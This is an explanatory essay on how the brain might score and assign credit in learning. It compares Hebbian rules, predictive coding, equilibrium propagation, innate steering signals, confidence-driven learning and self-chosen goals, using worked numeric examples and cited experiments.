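Computer scientists have tested how far local rules can get without a target. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* introduces SoftHebb, a network with up to five hidden layers that learn by soft competition and receive no feedback, target or error signals. With a simple classifier added on top, the network correctly identified 99.4 per cent of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. It scored 80.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and 27.3 per cent on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories. Random guessing would get 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, so the hidden layers had learned a lot about images. But the classifier learned from labels, and without some kind of teacher the network could not have attached the right names to the features it had found.

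Hua and colleagues compared SoftHebb with backpropagation on the same network design. They also tested a hybrid, in which the Hebbian rule sets the size of each change to a connection and a signal from outside that connection sets the direction of the change. The table gives the percentage of test images each method classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories.

| Test | Hebbian only | Hebbian with direction signal | Backpropagation |
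|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.36 | 86.41 | 86.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.94 | 62.40 | 63.58 |
| ImageNet | 26.08 | 53.71 | 58.84 |

The Hebbian network comes fairly close to backpropagation with ten categories, but with a thousand it gets less than half as many right. Its results also depend heavily on the design. Hua and colleagues report that changing the architecture of such a network can make it perform worse than a single-layer network.

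Oja's rule made the two-input cell ignore its second input because that input varied less. If the first input had been the brightness of a scene and the second the ripeness of a fruit, the cell would have learned to discard the information a hungry animal needs. Inoue and colleagues found a similar problem with digits, where correlation-based rules strengthened connections from the central pixels, which many digits share, and missed the edges, where the differences are more informative. In a network with one hidden layer, their Hebbian rule reached 97.45 per cent accuracy on MNIST when backpropagation trained the output layer, against 98.26 per cent for backpropagation throughout. The gap was wider on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, at 46.07 against 55.27 per cent.

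Local rules do better in some respects. With one labelled example of each digit, Inoue and colleagues' network got 45 to 55 per cent right and beat backpropagation. With ten hidden layers and no negative weights allowed, it scored 91.33 per cent, while backpropagation fell to 11.35 per cent, barely better than guessing. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch later found that Hebbian networks could store less information about their inputs while keeping the same amount of useful information, at similar or slightly lower accuracy (*Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, 2026). That could matter to a brain, which spends energy to maintain every connection. Naming photographs is also a task that people chose, and an animal may need features that serve many purposes. Mice can learn something from exposure without reward.

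Some of the better results from methods called Hebbian rely on a score. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, reports the best results among unsupervised plasticity methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet. Its network learns features without labels, but it does minimise a loss based on how well each block of layers preserves the structure of its input.

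The direction signal in Hua and colleagues' hybrid uses a score more explicitly. On ImageNet, adding the signal recovers more than four-fifths of the accuracy that the purely Hebbian network lost, and in a larger standard network the hybrid reached 73.14 per cent, against 75.99 for backpropagation. The Hebbian part still contributes. When Hua and colleagues kept the directions but made every weight change the same size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a 20-layer network fell from 86.72 to 63.22 per cent.

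Hua and colleagues liken the direction signal to dopamine, which can turn the weakening of a connection into strengthening. The comparison is loose, because dopamine spreads to many connections at once, whereas the hybrid gives a separate direction to each connection, of which their deepest network has about 19 million. To find these directions, the computer calculates the whole gradient by backpropagation and keeps only the signs. The experiment therefore shows how valuable the right direction is, but not how a brain could work it out.

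Inoue and colleagues also tried a signal that a brain could broadcast more easily. Their program makes small random changes to the weights of the output layer, checks whether the network's error has gone up or down, and uses that one signal to adjust all the weights in that layer. Combined with Hebbian learning, this brought the network to 95.46 per cent on MNIST, two percentage points below the version whose output layer used backpropagation. Training also took many more passes through the data. They use the method only in the output layer because random changes throughout a deep network would make it very hard to tell which changes had helped.

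## The view that prediction supplies the score: self-supervision and predictive coding

Hua and colleagues' image network improved greatly once every connection received a direction in which to change, but a computer had to calculate those directions from labelled photographs. Animals rarely get labels, but they constantly find out whether what they expected to see, hear or feel happens. Some researchers therefore think that a brain learns mainly by comparing its predictions with what it then senses, which gives it error signals without a teacher.

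### The next moment as the target

Suppose a child watches a ball roll across the floor and expects it to move 4 centimetres between one glance and the next. The ball is at 10 centimetres, so the child expects it at 14, but it turns up at 16, an error of +2. If the child corrects the expected movement by half the error, it becomes 5 centimetres. The next prediction is 21, the ball reaches 22, and the expected movement becomes 5.5. This is the delta rule with the ball's next position in place of a teacher's answer. Each new position is used to correct the last prediction and as the starting point for the next one.

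A learner that gets better at predicting what it sees may come to represent things it cannot see. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, for example, a child can predict where it will come out only by keeping track of it while it is hidden. Engineers have used the same idea to train networks on video, with the next frame as the target.

But prediction errors do not show what is worth predicting. Leaves moving in the wind produce errors whenever a child looks at them, and a child who tried to eliminate all of those errors would learn little besides how leaves move.

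### From Helmholtz to free energy

Predictive coding is a more specific theory, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. The predictions can be about the present moment as well as the next one. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference in 1867. In the mid-twentieth century, Horace Barlow proposed that neurons save effort by not transmitting the predictable parts of their input. David Mumford later suggested that higher areas of the cortex send predictions down and that only the prediction errors travel up.

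Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned this into a working model of the visual cortex in 1999. They wanted to explain why a visual neuron's response depends on what lies outside the patch of the scene it responds to. Many neurons respond strongly to a short line but weakly if the line continues beyond the patch. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so a higher level can predict the middle of a long line from its ends. If the neuron signals the error in that prediction, a long line should produce a weaker response.

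Karl Friston extended the theory to the whole brain, and to action as well as perception, and called the result the free-energy principle. In this principle, "surprise" means the negative logarithm of the probability of what the organism senses. Engineers score a language model's prediction of the next word in the same way. An organism usually cannot calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is a substitute that uses a guess about the causes and is never lower than the surprise. The organism can reduce free energy by improving the guess or by acting to change what it senses.

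Free energy is much easier to handle under simple assumptions. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, assumes that the activity at each level follows a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction, and that the network settles on one best guess for each activity. The free energy is then, apart from a constant, half the sum of the squared differences between activities and predictions. Researchers call this sum the energy of the network.

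### Settling first, then learning

A predictive-coding network lowers its energy in two steps. With the input fixed, the activities of the other units first change until they settle. Then each connection changes according to

change = η × mismatch at the receiving unit × activity of the predicting unit

(Stenlund adds a factor for units that respond nonlinearly.)

When the input itself is the target, this rule can change the weights exactly as Oja's rule does. Suppose one upper unit predicts inputs of 2 and 1 through the weights from the earlier example of Oja's rule. The unit settles at 2, the same as the cell's output in that example, and the weight changes are also the same. However, a predictive-coding circuit computes the mismatches between the inputs and its predictions, which a cell following Oja's rule might never do.

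For tasks with labels, engineers often reverse the direction, so that predictions run from the input to the output. In the shortest such chain, an input x connects through a weight w₁ to a middle unit z, which connects through w₂ to an output y. Its energy is

½ (z − w₁x)² + ½ (y − w₂z)²

Let the input be 1, both weights 1 and the target 2. Before the target arrives, the middle unit is at 1 and the network predicts an output of 1. Fixing the output at 2 creates a mismatch of 1 there and leaves none at the middle unit. The middle unit then moves in the direction that lowers the energy. With a step size of 0.25, it goes from 1 to 1.25, then 1.375, then about 1.44. It settles at 1.5, where both mismatches are 0.5.

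The weights change only after this. The change in w₁ is proportional to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the change in w₂ to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Backpropagation leaves the middle unit at 1. The output error of 1 gives w₂ a change of 1 × 1 = 1, and passing the error back through w₂ also gives w₁ a change of 1.

The rule for changing connections is local, but settling is less so. Stenlund points out that a unit needs a weighted sum of the errors from the next level, using the same weights that carry the predictions. Forward and backward connections therefore have to match, a requirement that is also a standard objection to backpropagation in the brain. The requirement is easier to meet here because the rule changes both connections in a pair by the same amount, so they stay matched if they start out matched.

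### The score behind the local rules

In this chain the local rules amount to exact gradient descent on a single score. Innocenti shows that the middle unit always settles at (w₁x + w₂y) / (1 + w₂²), and that the energy is then

(y − w₁w₂x)² / 2(1 + w₂²)

The numerator of this fraction is the squared output error, so the score is the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w₂². In the example the score is 1/4, which equals half the sum of the two squared mismatches (0.125 + 0.125). Its slopes are −0.5 for w₁ and −0.75 for w₂, which match the changes above with the sign reversed. The second weight changes more because raising it both brings the output closer to the target, which accounts for 0.5, and makes the divisor larger, which accounts for the other 0.25.

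The divisor comes from the bell curves, which give the middle unit a variance of 1 around its prediction. The weight w₂ multiplies that variance by w₂², and the output adds its own variance of 1, for a total of 1 + w₂². An output error of a given size therefore counts for less when the output's predicted variance is larger.

Innocenti proves a similar result for all linear networks, whose units add up their weighted inputs. In a chain of ten connections, each of strength 1, the divisor is 10, so each mismatch is a tenth of the output error. Nonlinear networks generally have no such formula, but Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, show that if the activities settle fully with the output fixed at the target, the weight changes still follow the gradient of the settled energy.

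No part of the chain calculates the settled energy or divides by 1 + w₂², but the mismatches do affect what the chain learns. If the target changes from 2 to 0, the middle unit settles at 0.5, both mismatches become −0.5, and the weight changes become −0.5 and −0.25. Unlike the Hebbian connection's weight changes, these depend on the target, so if signals carry the mismatches, the network has a computed score.

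This complicates the search for gradients in the brain. Innocenti notes that a brain could follow the gradients of many local scores without its connections following the gradient of the task loss. A physiologist who expected the chain's two weights to change equally would find that one changed 50 per cent more than the other, and might wrongly conclude that the chain was not descending any score.

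### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz found in 2017 that predictive coding comes close to backpropagation if the network gives much more importance to the first mismatch than to the second. If the first counts nine times as much, the middle unit settles at 1.1 and the weight changes are 0.90 and 0.99. The activities then stay close to their values before the target arrived, which backpropagation leaves unchanged.

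The match can be exact if the weights change at the right times. Before the middle unit moves, the output mismatch is 1 and the middle unit's activity is 1, so w₂ changes by 1. If the middle unit then takes one step with a step size of 1, its activity rises to 2, its own mismatch becomes 1, and w₁ also changes by 1. Innocenti reviews proofs that this works in much larger networks, but a brain would need some way to time the changes at every level.

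Very wide networks may not need this arrangement. Suppose the output is the average of 100 middle units, so each output weight is 0.01. The squares of these weights add up to 0.01, the divisor is 1.01, and the settled energy is almost the same as the ordinary loss. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) prove in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* that in linear networks scaled to keep learning stable, the two gradients converge as the width grows relative to the depth. They also found close agreement in nonlinear networks, including image classifiers and small language models, but trained these for only 100 steps. The deepest models took up to 100,000 steps to settle.

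Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the brain could use predictive coding in place of backpropagation, because the brain is much wider than it is deep. They compare the 5,000 to 10,000 connections of a typical neuron with the six layers of the cortex. The comparison is rough, because each cortical area has its own six layers and a visual signal passes through several areas. But it shows that local mismatches could produce nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation, without a separate backward calculation.

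### Equilibrium propagation and the ImageNet result

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, obtains a gradient by comparing two settled states of a system. It suits physical systems that settle by themselves, such as networks of springs or electrical resistors. The system first settles with only the input applied. A weak force then pulls the output slightly toward the target, and the system settles again. Each connection changes according to the difference in its effect on the system's energy between the two states, divided by the strength of the pull. As the pull gets weaker, these changes approach the gradient of the cost function that defines the pull. Researchers have built small systems from resistors and elastic materials that learn this way or by close variants.

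The first state is easy to find in predictive-coding networks because an ordinary forward pass leaves no mismatches. In the chain, a pull of strength 0.05 moves the middle unit from 1 to about 1.045. Dividing the resulting weight changes by 0.05 gives 0.91 and 0.95. Pulling once toward the target and once away from it, then combining the results, is even more accurate.

| Method | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
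|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predictive coding, output fixed at the target | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same, with the first mismatch counting nine times as much | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Predictive coding with precisely timed changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equilibrium propagation, one pull of 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Equilibrium propagation, pulls toward and away | 1.01 | 1.00 |

In June 2026 Kerjan and colleagues used the version with two pulls to train a ten-layer predictive-coding network on the full ImageNet collection. Earlier work on such networks had not attempted the full collection. The network's five highest-ranked categories left out the correct one for 13.23 per cent of test images, compared with 12.2 per cent when backpropagation trained the same design. Training took 18 days on one graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. With a single pull in a random direction,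 training took 10 days and the error was 14.02 per cent.

This is strong evidence that settling can solve credit assignment in a large network, at least in a computer simulation. But the network learned from labels, so the experiment did not test whether it would have learned as much by predicting its own input. The total energy also often rose while the network was settling, but equilibrium propagation only requires a state where small changes make no difference to the energy, which need not be the state with the lowest energy.

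Kerjan and colleagues also tested a variant that moves the output part of the way to the target and fixes it there. They note that the resulting weight changes do not in general follow a gradient or minimise any objective, however small the move. (Fixing the output fully at the target, as in the chain, does have an objective, the settled energy.) A network can therefore have a target and error signals at every level without its weight changes reducing any single score. On CIFAR-100 the variant worked about as well as pulling the output, but it did worse on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The missing objective may not be the cause, because pulls based on squared error have an objective and also did worse there than pulls based on the usual classification loss.

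Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) report in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* that standard predictive-coding networks get worse beyond about seven layers, because the energy gathers near the output and the early layers receive almost no signal. They joined the ends of a short chain of layers into a loop, so that signals could go round many times while errors travelled only a short distance. One such network solved 99.3 per cent of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. The looped networks took longer to settle on harder puzzles and could use more steps than they had in training. A loop is also closer to the cortex, where connections between areas usually run both ways.

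### Whether settling first makes learning better

The methods that approximate backpropagation let activity change only slightly before the weights change. The proponents of prospective configuration, a principle they set out in 2024, think this loses the main benefit of settling. On their account, neurons first settle into the pattern of activity that the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to preserve that pattern. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the new activity follows.

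Suppose that the sight of a café leads someone to expect music and the smell of coffee, each with a strength of 1. One day there is coffee but no music. In a network with one middle unit and weights of 1, backpropagation weakens the connection from the middle unit to music and also the shared connection from the sight of the café to the middle unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation of music falls to 0.81, but the expectation of coffee, which was correct, also falls, to 0.90. Under predictive coding, the middle unit settles at two-thirds before the weights change. This leaves a positive mismatch for coffee, so the connection to coffee gets stronger and makes up for most of the weakening of the shared connection. The expectations become 0.92 for music and 0.99 for coffee. The expectation of coffee therefore falls about half as much as the expectation of music under backpropagation,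 and about a sixth as much under predictive coding.

The proponents compared the two methods on tasks that resemble an animal's circumstances, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Predictive coding did better when the network had to learn from one example at a time, or from few examples in total. It also did better on three standard reinforcement-learning tasks, when the network alternated between two sets of clothing categories, and when the experimenters periodically reshuffled the meanings of some of its outputs.

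Proponents of predictive coding also applied it to an experiment on human movement. People moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it one way against a blue background and the other way against a red one. Later, some of them felt the "blue" push once against a red background. If they had linked the pushes only to the colours, this should not have affected their next movement against blue, but it did. A small predictive-coding network behaved the same way, because the push reactivated the unit that represented the blue situation while the network was settling. With backpropagation, that unit stayed inactive, so its connections could not change. The experiment is good evidence that people work out what situation they are in before they learn from the feedback. It is weaker evidence for predictive coding, because abstract statistical models had already explained the result and the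 proponents built their network for this task.

Innocenti reports that the gains in learning speed are not consistent across data, networks and training methods, and attributes some of them to the shape of the loss. When all the weights are close to zero, backpropagation makes only small changes to them. If both weights in the chain are 0.1 and the target is 2, it changes each by about 0.20. Predictive coding changes the first by about the same amount but the second by 0.59, because the middle unit has already moved toward a more useful value. The advantage grows with depth, which may be why predictive coding learned faster in a narrow network of 15 layers. Innocenti expects backpropagation to be at least as fast in wide networks with shortcuts between layers and modern training methods.

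Innocenti and colleagues add that this way of learning faster becomes unstable as networks get wider or deeper. In the wide, stable networks they studied, predictive coding behaves like backpropagation and loses its advantage. They leave open whether another way of scaling could preserve both stability and the advantage. Until someone finds one, it is hard to claim both that the brain approximates backpropagation because it is wide and that it learns better because its activity settles before its synapses change.

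### Errors spread over time

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) proposes that the same neurons represent first the prediction and then the outcome, and that the error is the change in their activity. This rejects the assumption, common in circuit models, that some neurons carry activities and others carry mismatches. The chain shows how the proposal could work. Its middle unit was at 1 before the target arrived and at 1.5 after settling, so its activity changed by 0.5, which equals its mismatch. A connection that could detect this change would not need a separate neuron to carry the error.

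O'Reilly thinks the brain sets up the comparison in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain with connections to and from most of the cortex. In the visual system, the relevant part is the pulvinar. Many weak connections from higher visual areas first produce a pattern of activity there that serves as the prediction. A few very strong connections from lower areas then fire in a burst and replace it with a pattern that represents the outcome. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, and two-way connections spread the change through the cortical levels. The cycle takes about 200 milliseconds, so the brain could make and correct about five predictions a second.

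Each connection then has to turn a rise or fall in activity into a change in strength. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes compete, one strengthening the connection and the other weakening it. Both respond to the calcium that enters an active neuron, but the strengthening enzyme responds faster, so it outweighs the other when activity rises. When activity falls, the slower enzyme still reflects the earlier, higher level, and the connection weakens.

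O'Reilly describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues that tested this in neurons outside the body. They made the neurons on both sides of a connection fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and at the same or a different rate for the next 100, and repeated the pattern ten times. Going from 25 to 50 spikes a second strengthened the connection, and going from 50 to 25 weakened it. Steady firing at either rate produced no net change. A standard Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening from steady firing at 50, because that involves the most joint activity.

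The result supports a rule that responds to changes in activity. But because the experimenters imposed both rates, it does not show that a rise in activity in a living brain means an outcome exceeded a prediction. O'Reilly makes the larger claim that no other theory explains cortical learning adequately. That claim relies heavily on the success of backpropagation in engineering, but evolution may have found methods that engineers have not, or managed with less powerful ones.

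### Whether free energy explains too much

Critics of the free-energy principle object that it explains nothing because it fits any system. A marble in a bowl spends most of its time near the bottom. If we take the probability of each position from how often the marble is there, the marble moves to a less surprising place whenever it rolls back down, even though it predicts nothing. People's behaviour is just as easy to fit. Someone who stays in a dark, quiet room avoids surprises, and if someone else goes out dancing, we can say that they expected to dance. If there is always some set of expectations under which a system minimises free energy, then knowing that the brain minimises it doesn't help us understand how the brain works.

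This objection succeeds against the bare principle, under which free energy is an attributed score and a very permissive one. It fails against models that specify which cells carry predictions, which signals carry errors and when connections change, because evidence can show those models to be wrong. O'Reilly argues that this has already happened to the standard version of predictive coding. In that model, only errors travel upward beyond the first level, but higher areas of the cortex also represent what is actually there, and O'Reilly finds no significant evidence for the strict separation of cells that the model needs. Whether any neurons signal errors has to be tested with recordings from living brains. The experiment with 25 and 50 spikes a second also tested O'Reilly's own model, since strengthening of connections under steady firing at 50 would have counted against it.

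The success of a circuit model does not confirm the free-energy principle. If steady firing had strengthened the connections, the result would have counted against O'Reilly's model, but a defender of the principle could have described the strengthening as minimising free energy under different expectations.

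## The view that learners score themselves: innate signals, confidence and chosen goals

Some researchers think that the brain's scores come from what learners care about. A child watching leaves in the wind makes many prediction errors but has little reason to care about them, while the same child cares a great deal about a wasp, a biscuit or a parent's frown. On this view, learners judge their own situation and performance, and these judgements control what they learn. The judgements could come from innate reactions, from a sense of how sure learners are, or from goals they set themselves.

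### Innate reactions as teachers

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and colleagues suggest that the brain's cost functions appear in a useful order, so that a baby learns about simple visual contrasts before faces. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone argues that evolution built many such functions to suit what each species has to learn. Beavers, for example, might find it rewarding to pick up sticks. Survival would make a poor training signal, because an animal that dies can no longer learn.

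Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed a similar idea into a theory of the whole brain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and starts life with more or less random connections. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely determine its wiring. It produces innate reactions to things like pain and food, which supply the rewards and corrections that the rest of the brain learns from.

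The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. The superior colliculus, a region of the brainstem, responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. Such a detector could make someone jump at a skittering spider, but Byrnes points out that it would also respond to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that sat still.

What a child learns from one innate cue can also help the child learn from another. Marblestone's essay describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant learns to recognize hands and gaze direction without labels. The infant has a built-in detector for one object setting another in motion, and learns what hands look like because hands usually do the moving. An innate face detector then draws attention to the eyes, and the infant learns which way people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at their hands.

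### How an old reaction could attach to a new concept

People also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider on their back, although the brainstem cannot understand the sentence. Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the genes cannot connect the fear reaction directly to the neurons that represent spiders, because each person's cortex learns its own representations and the genome cannot specify those neurons in advance.

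Byrnes's solution is a circuit, probably in the amygdala or striatum, that learns to predict the innate reaction. It receives many signals from the cortex, most of them irrelevant. Suppose someone is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs across the floor. The brainstem detects the movement and produces a jolt of alarm, counted here as 1. The circuit had predicted 0, so its error is 1. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, the connections from "spider" and "concert" both rise from 0 to 0.2, because both ideas were active.

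The next daydream about a concert produces a prediction of 0.2 but no alarm, so the concert connection falls to 0.16. The next spider causes alarm, so the spider connection rises to 0.36. With more experience, the concert connection approaches 0 and the spider connection approaches 1. Hearing the word "spider" activates some of the same cortical neurons as seeing a spider, so the word now produces a strong prediction of alarm, which can set off the alarm by itself.

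Byrnes adds that a sudden movement captures attention and pushes the concert out of mind before the connections change. The connections also stay more or less fixed while a person is only imagining things. Otherwise, every harmless thought about spiders would weaken the fear.

The same process could work for things that no human ancestor encountered. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed because the computer scientist Yann LeCun has heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. A circuit that had learned to predict shame in earlier social situations might respond to this one too, because the cortex represents what the situations have in common.

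In this account, the brain itself supplies the correct answers that the circuit learns from, as in supervised learning. But the circuit's error measures how well it predicted alarm, not how well the person is doing. According to Marblestone's essay, the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these circuits, one of which predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. That prediction comes closest to a score for the whole person. The other circuits could all improve even if nothing added up their errors.

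Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, somewhat less confident about the role of attention, and least confident about the specific circuits he proposes for compassion, spite and the wish for admiration. Marblestone calls the theory very speculative. In its favour, he cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. But those regions also regulate functions such as body temperature and sleep, which could require many cell types whether or not the regions help train the cortex.

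A reader of Byrnes's series also questioned the claim that the cortex starts from scratch. The reader suggested that genes might give a few neurons in the learning subsystem useful connections at birth, and asked how else newborn opossums could find a teat. Byrnes replied that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally, and that a few ready-made connections would change little in the theory. The second point seems right, because the innate reactions would still be needed to train the rest of the subsystem.

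### Confidence in place of feedback

Innate reactions are little help to a radiologist examining mammograms, and most of the radiologist's judgements get no prompt correction, because only surgery can show for certain whether a suspicious spot was a tumour. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* uses this example to examine how people could learn from such decisions. They may treat feeling sure as a sign that they were right. In support of this, the study found that people who were better at judging their own accuracy learned more without feedback.

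In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with 29 women in a brain scanner. A patch of blurred stripes appeared against visual noise for a tenth of a second. The stripes were tilted 20 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise from a vertical or horizontal axis. The participants rated their confidence and then chose a direction. Nobody ever told them whether they were right.

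The researchers measured how much contrast each participant needed to get about 80 per cent of the answers right. During training, which used only one of the two axes, the contrast they needed fell from 8.64 to 7.68 per cent. In later tests the participants had improved on the trained axis but not the other, and the effect was still detectable ten weeks later.

Guggenmos and colleagues explain the improvement with a modified Hebbian rule:

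change = η × (confidence − expected confidence) × input × output

Expected confidence is a running average of earlier ratings. In the earlier example, with an input of 2, an output of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the plain Hebbian rule adds 0.2 to the connection. If the learner's confidence is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and expected confidence is 0.5, the new rule adds 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.06. If confidence is only 0.3, the rule subtracts 0.04. The formula includes a judgement about performance but no correct answer.

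The rule can help only if confidence is related to accuracy. In this experiment, participants' accuracy was near chance when they felt least sure and rose with their confidence. The rule therefore tended to strengthen connections when the evidence was clear. In the model fitted to the participants' answers, training strengthened the connections from each stripe detector to the matching answer and weakened those to the opposite answer.

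Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with the difference between confidence and expected confidence. Participants with a stronger response tended to learn more. The correlation was 0.40 in the left ventral striatum and 0.27 in the right, where it was not statistically significant.

The experiment by Guggenmos and colleagues is good evidence that the brain carries such a signal, but weaker evidence that the signal drives learning, because they did not change anyone's confidence to see whether learning changed with it. Participants also saw far more stripes on the trained axis, so exposure alone could explain why only that axis improved. And since participants had to rate their confidence every time, the experiment doesn't show whether the signal would occur if they weren't asked.

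Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides (2024), in *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*, compared confidence with real feedback. Their 23 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and could bet on their answer to double the points they would win or lose. They saw the result on half of the trials. On the other half, they tended to treat a bet as if it had been a win, and were more likely to repeat a response they had bet on when the same kind of stimulus came up next. A model in which people learned from confidence on every trial, even when they also saw the result, fitted their choices best.

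This supports the idea that confidence can reinforce a choice, but the participants had been asked to think about how many points they had probably won, and they might not have done so spontaneously. The brain scans also complicate the earlier result. Signals for confidence appeared higher in the striatum than signals for real feedback, and the two seemed to combine in a neighbouring structure. If so, confidence does not simply replace reward in the same circuit.

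### Confidence that grows without new information

Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, looked for a similar process in choices between things of different value. In each of 11 blocks, 64 people learned the values of five new symbols by repeatedly choosing between two of them. Each choice earned them a scratch card with 50 fields, each blank or containing a one-euro coin. In the critical part of each block, which lasted 5 to 15 trials, the card stayed covered. The participants knew they would get the hidden money later, but they learned nothing new about the symbols.

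When participants could see the cards, they got better at choosing the more valuable symbol, improving from 63 per cent correct in the first part of a block to 77 per cent in the last. While the cards were covered, their accuracy did not change significantly, but their confidence rose. They also seemed to choose more consistently when the same pair came up again, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

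In the model that fitted best, feeling more confident than usual about a choice makes the chosen symbol seem more valuable. Suppose two symbols pay 22 and 20 coins on average, but early luck has led someone to value them at 19 and 23. This person picks the worse symbol, feels unusually confident and values it even more. The next time, they feel more confident still, although they have not uncovered another card.

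The model predicted a small rise in accuracy while the cards were covered, but the experiment found none. The predicted rise was at most about one percentage point over ten trials, which the experiment could easily have missed. A simpler model, in which choosing a symbol makes it seem more valuable regardless of the person's confidence, produced much the same behaviour but fitted the choices less well. Ptasczynski and colleagues are therefore cautious about the mechanism. They did find that people whose valuations changed more after real rewards also tended to change them more with confidence (a correlation of 0.52), so the two kinds of learning may have something in common.

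One likely reason that confidence improves people's eyesight but not their choice of symbols is that every picture of stripes contains new evidence about stripes, whereas a covered card contains no evidence about what is under it. Confidence can help a learner make better use of information but can't supply information the learner never received. Ptasczynski and colleagues suggest that reinforcing one's own preferences might still keep them from fading in memory, or might just be a side effect of a process that is useful elsewhere.

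### Goals that lose their pull

People also pursue goals that neither instinct nor a teacher gave them. Gershman mentions a man who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs. To explain where such goals come from, Gershman proposes that learners choose the goal with the highest expected prediction error:

expected prediction error = value reached − value expected

Suppose getting out of a maze is worth 1, with no discount for delay. At the entrance, a walker thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of getting out, so she expects a value of 0.3. Halfway through she raises this to 0.5, an error of +0.2, and then she gets out, which adds another +0.5. The errors add up to 0.7, the value she reached minus the value she expected at the start, because the halfway estimate cancels out. Once she knows the maze well, she expects a value of 1 at the entrance and both errors are zero.

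The goal has then lost its pull. A learner who only wanted reward would walk the same maze for ever, but one who wants positive prediction errors will look for something else. The same reasoning applies to a pianist who is deciding what to practise:

| Piece | Chance of success with the best approach | Chance the pianist expects | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
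| Harder than it looks, and impossible | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Obviously impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult but within reach | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 |

Gershman calls this a subjective function because it depends on the learner's own expectations. Two equally good pianists would rate the same piece differently if one expected to fail. People sometimes return to pieces they have mastered, so Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error. If value has a weight of one fifth in the mixture, the mastered piece scores 0.2 and the difficult one 0.56.

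The theory fits some of what people do. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, most children told to fetch a pencil took one they could easily reach, while children invited to make a game of it more often jumped for a pencil higher up. In a gambling experiment, people's reported happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. But these findings show only that children make up goals and that people enjoy good surprises, which many other theories could also explain.

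Expecting to do better than one expects is also odd. Gershman addresses this by holding the original expectation fixed while the learner works out what a better approach could achieve. But a beginner usually doesn't know the best approach to a piece, and would have to guess it from what they can already do. Gershman acknowledges that the idea is not yet a practical algorithm.

### Choosing tasks by progress

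A learner could avoid this difficulty by choosing tasks on which they have recently improved. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested this with an online game. The 382 participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and immediately found out whether they were right. The monsters came from four families. In the easiest, one visible feature determined the answer. Another had an extra feature that made no difference, and a harder one required players to combine two features. In the last family, the answers were random, so nobody could learn them.

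After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, participants made 250 more guesses about whichever families they liked. Half of them knew there would be a test on all four families. This group spent 37 per cent of their guesses on the random family, while the others spent 33 per cent on the easiest one.

Ten and colleagues measured progress by comparing the earlier and later parts of a player's last 15 guesses about a family. Someone who went from 40 to 70 per cent right had made 30 points of progress, while someone who stayed at 50 per cent on the random family or at 100 per cent on the easiest had made none. A model that used both progress and the percentage of correct answers predicted people's choices better than a model that used only one of them, and it fitted best for more than 70 per cent of participants in each group.

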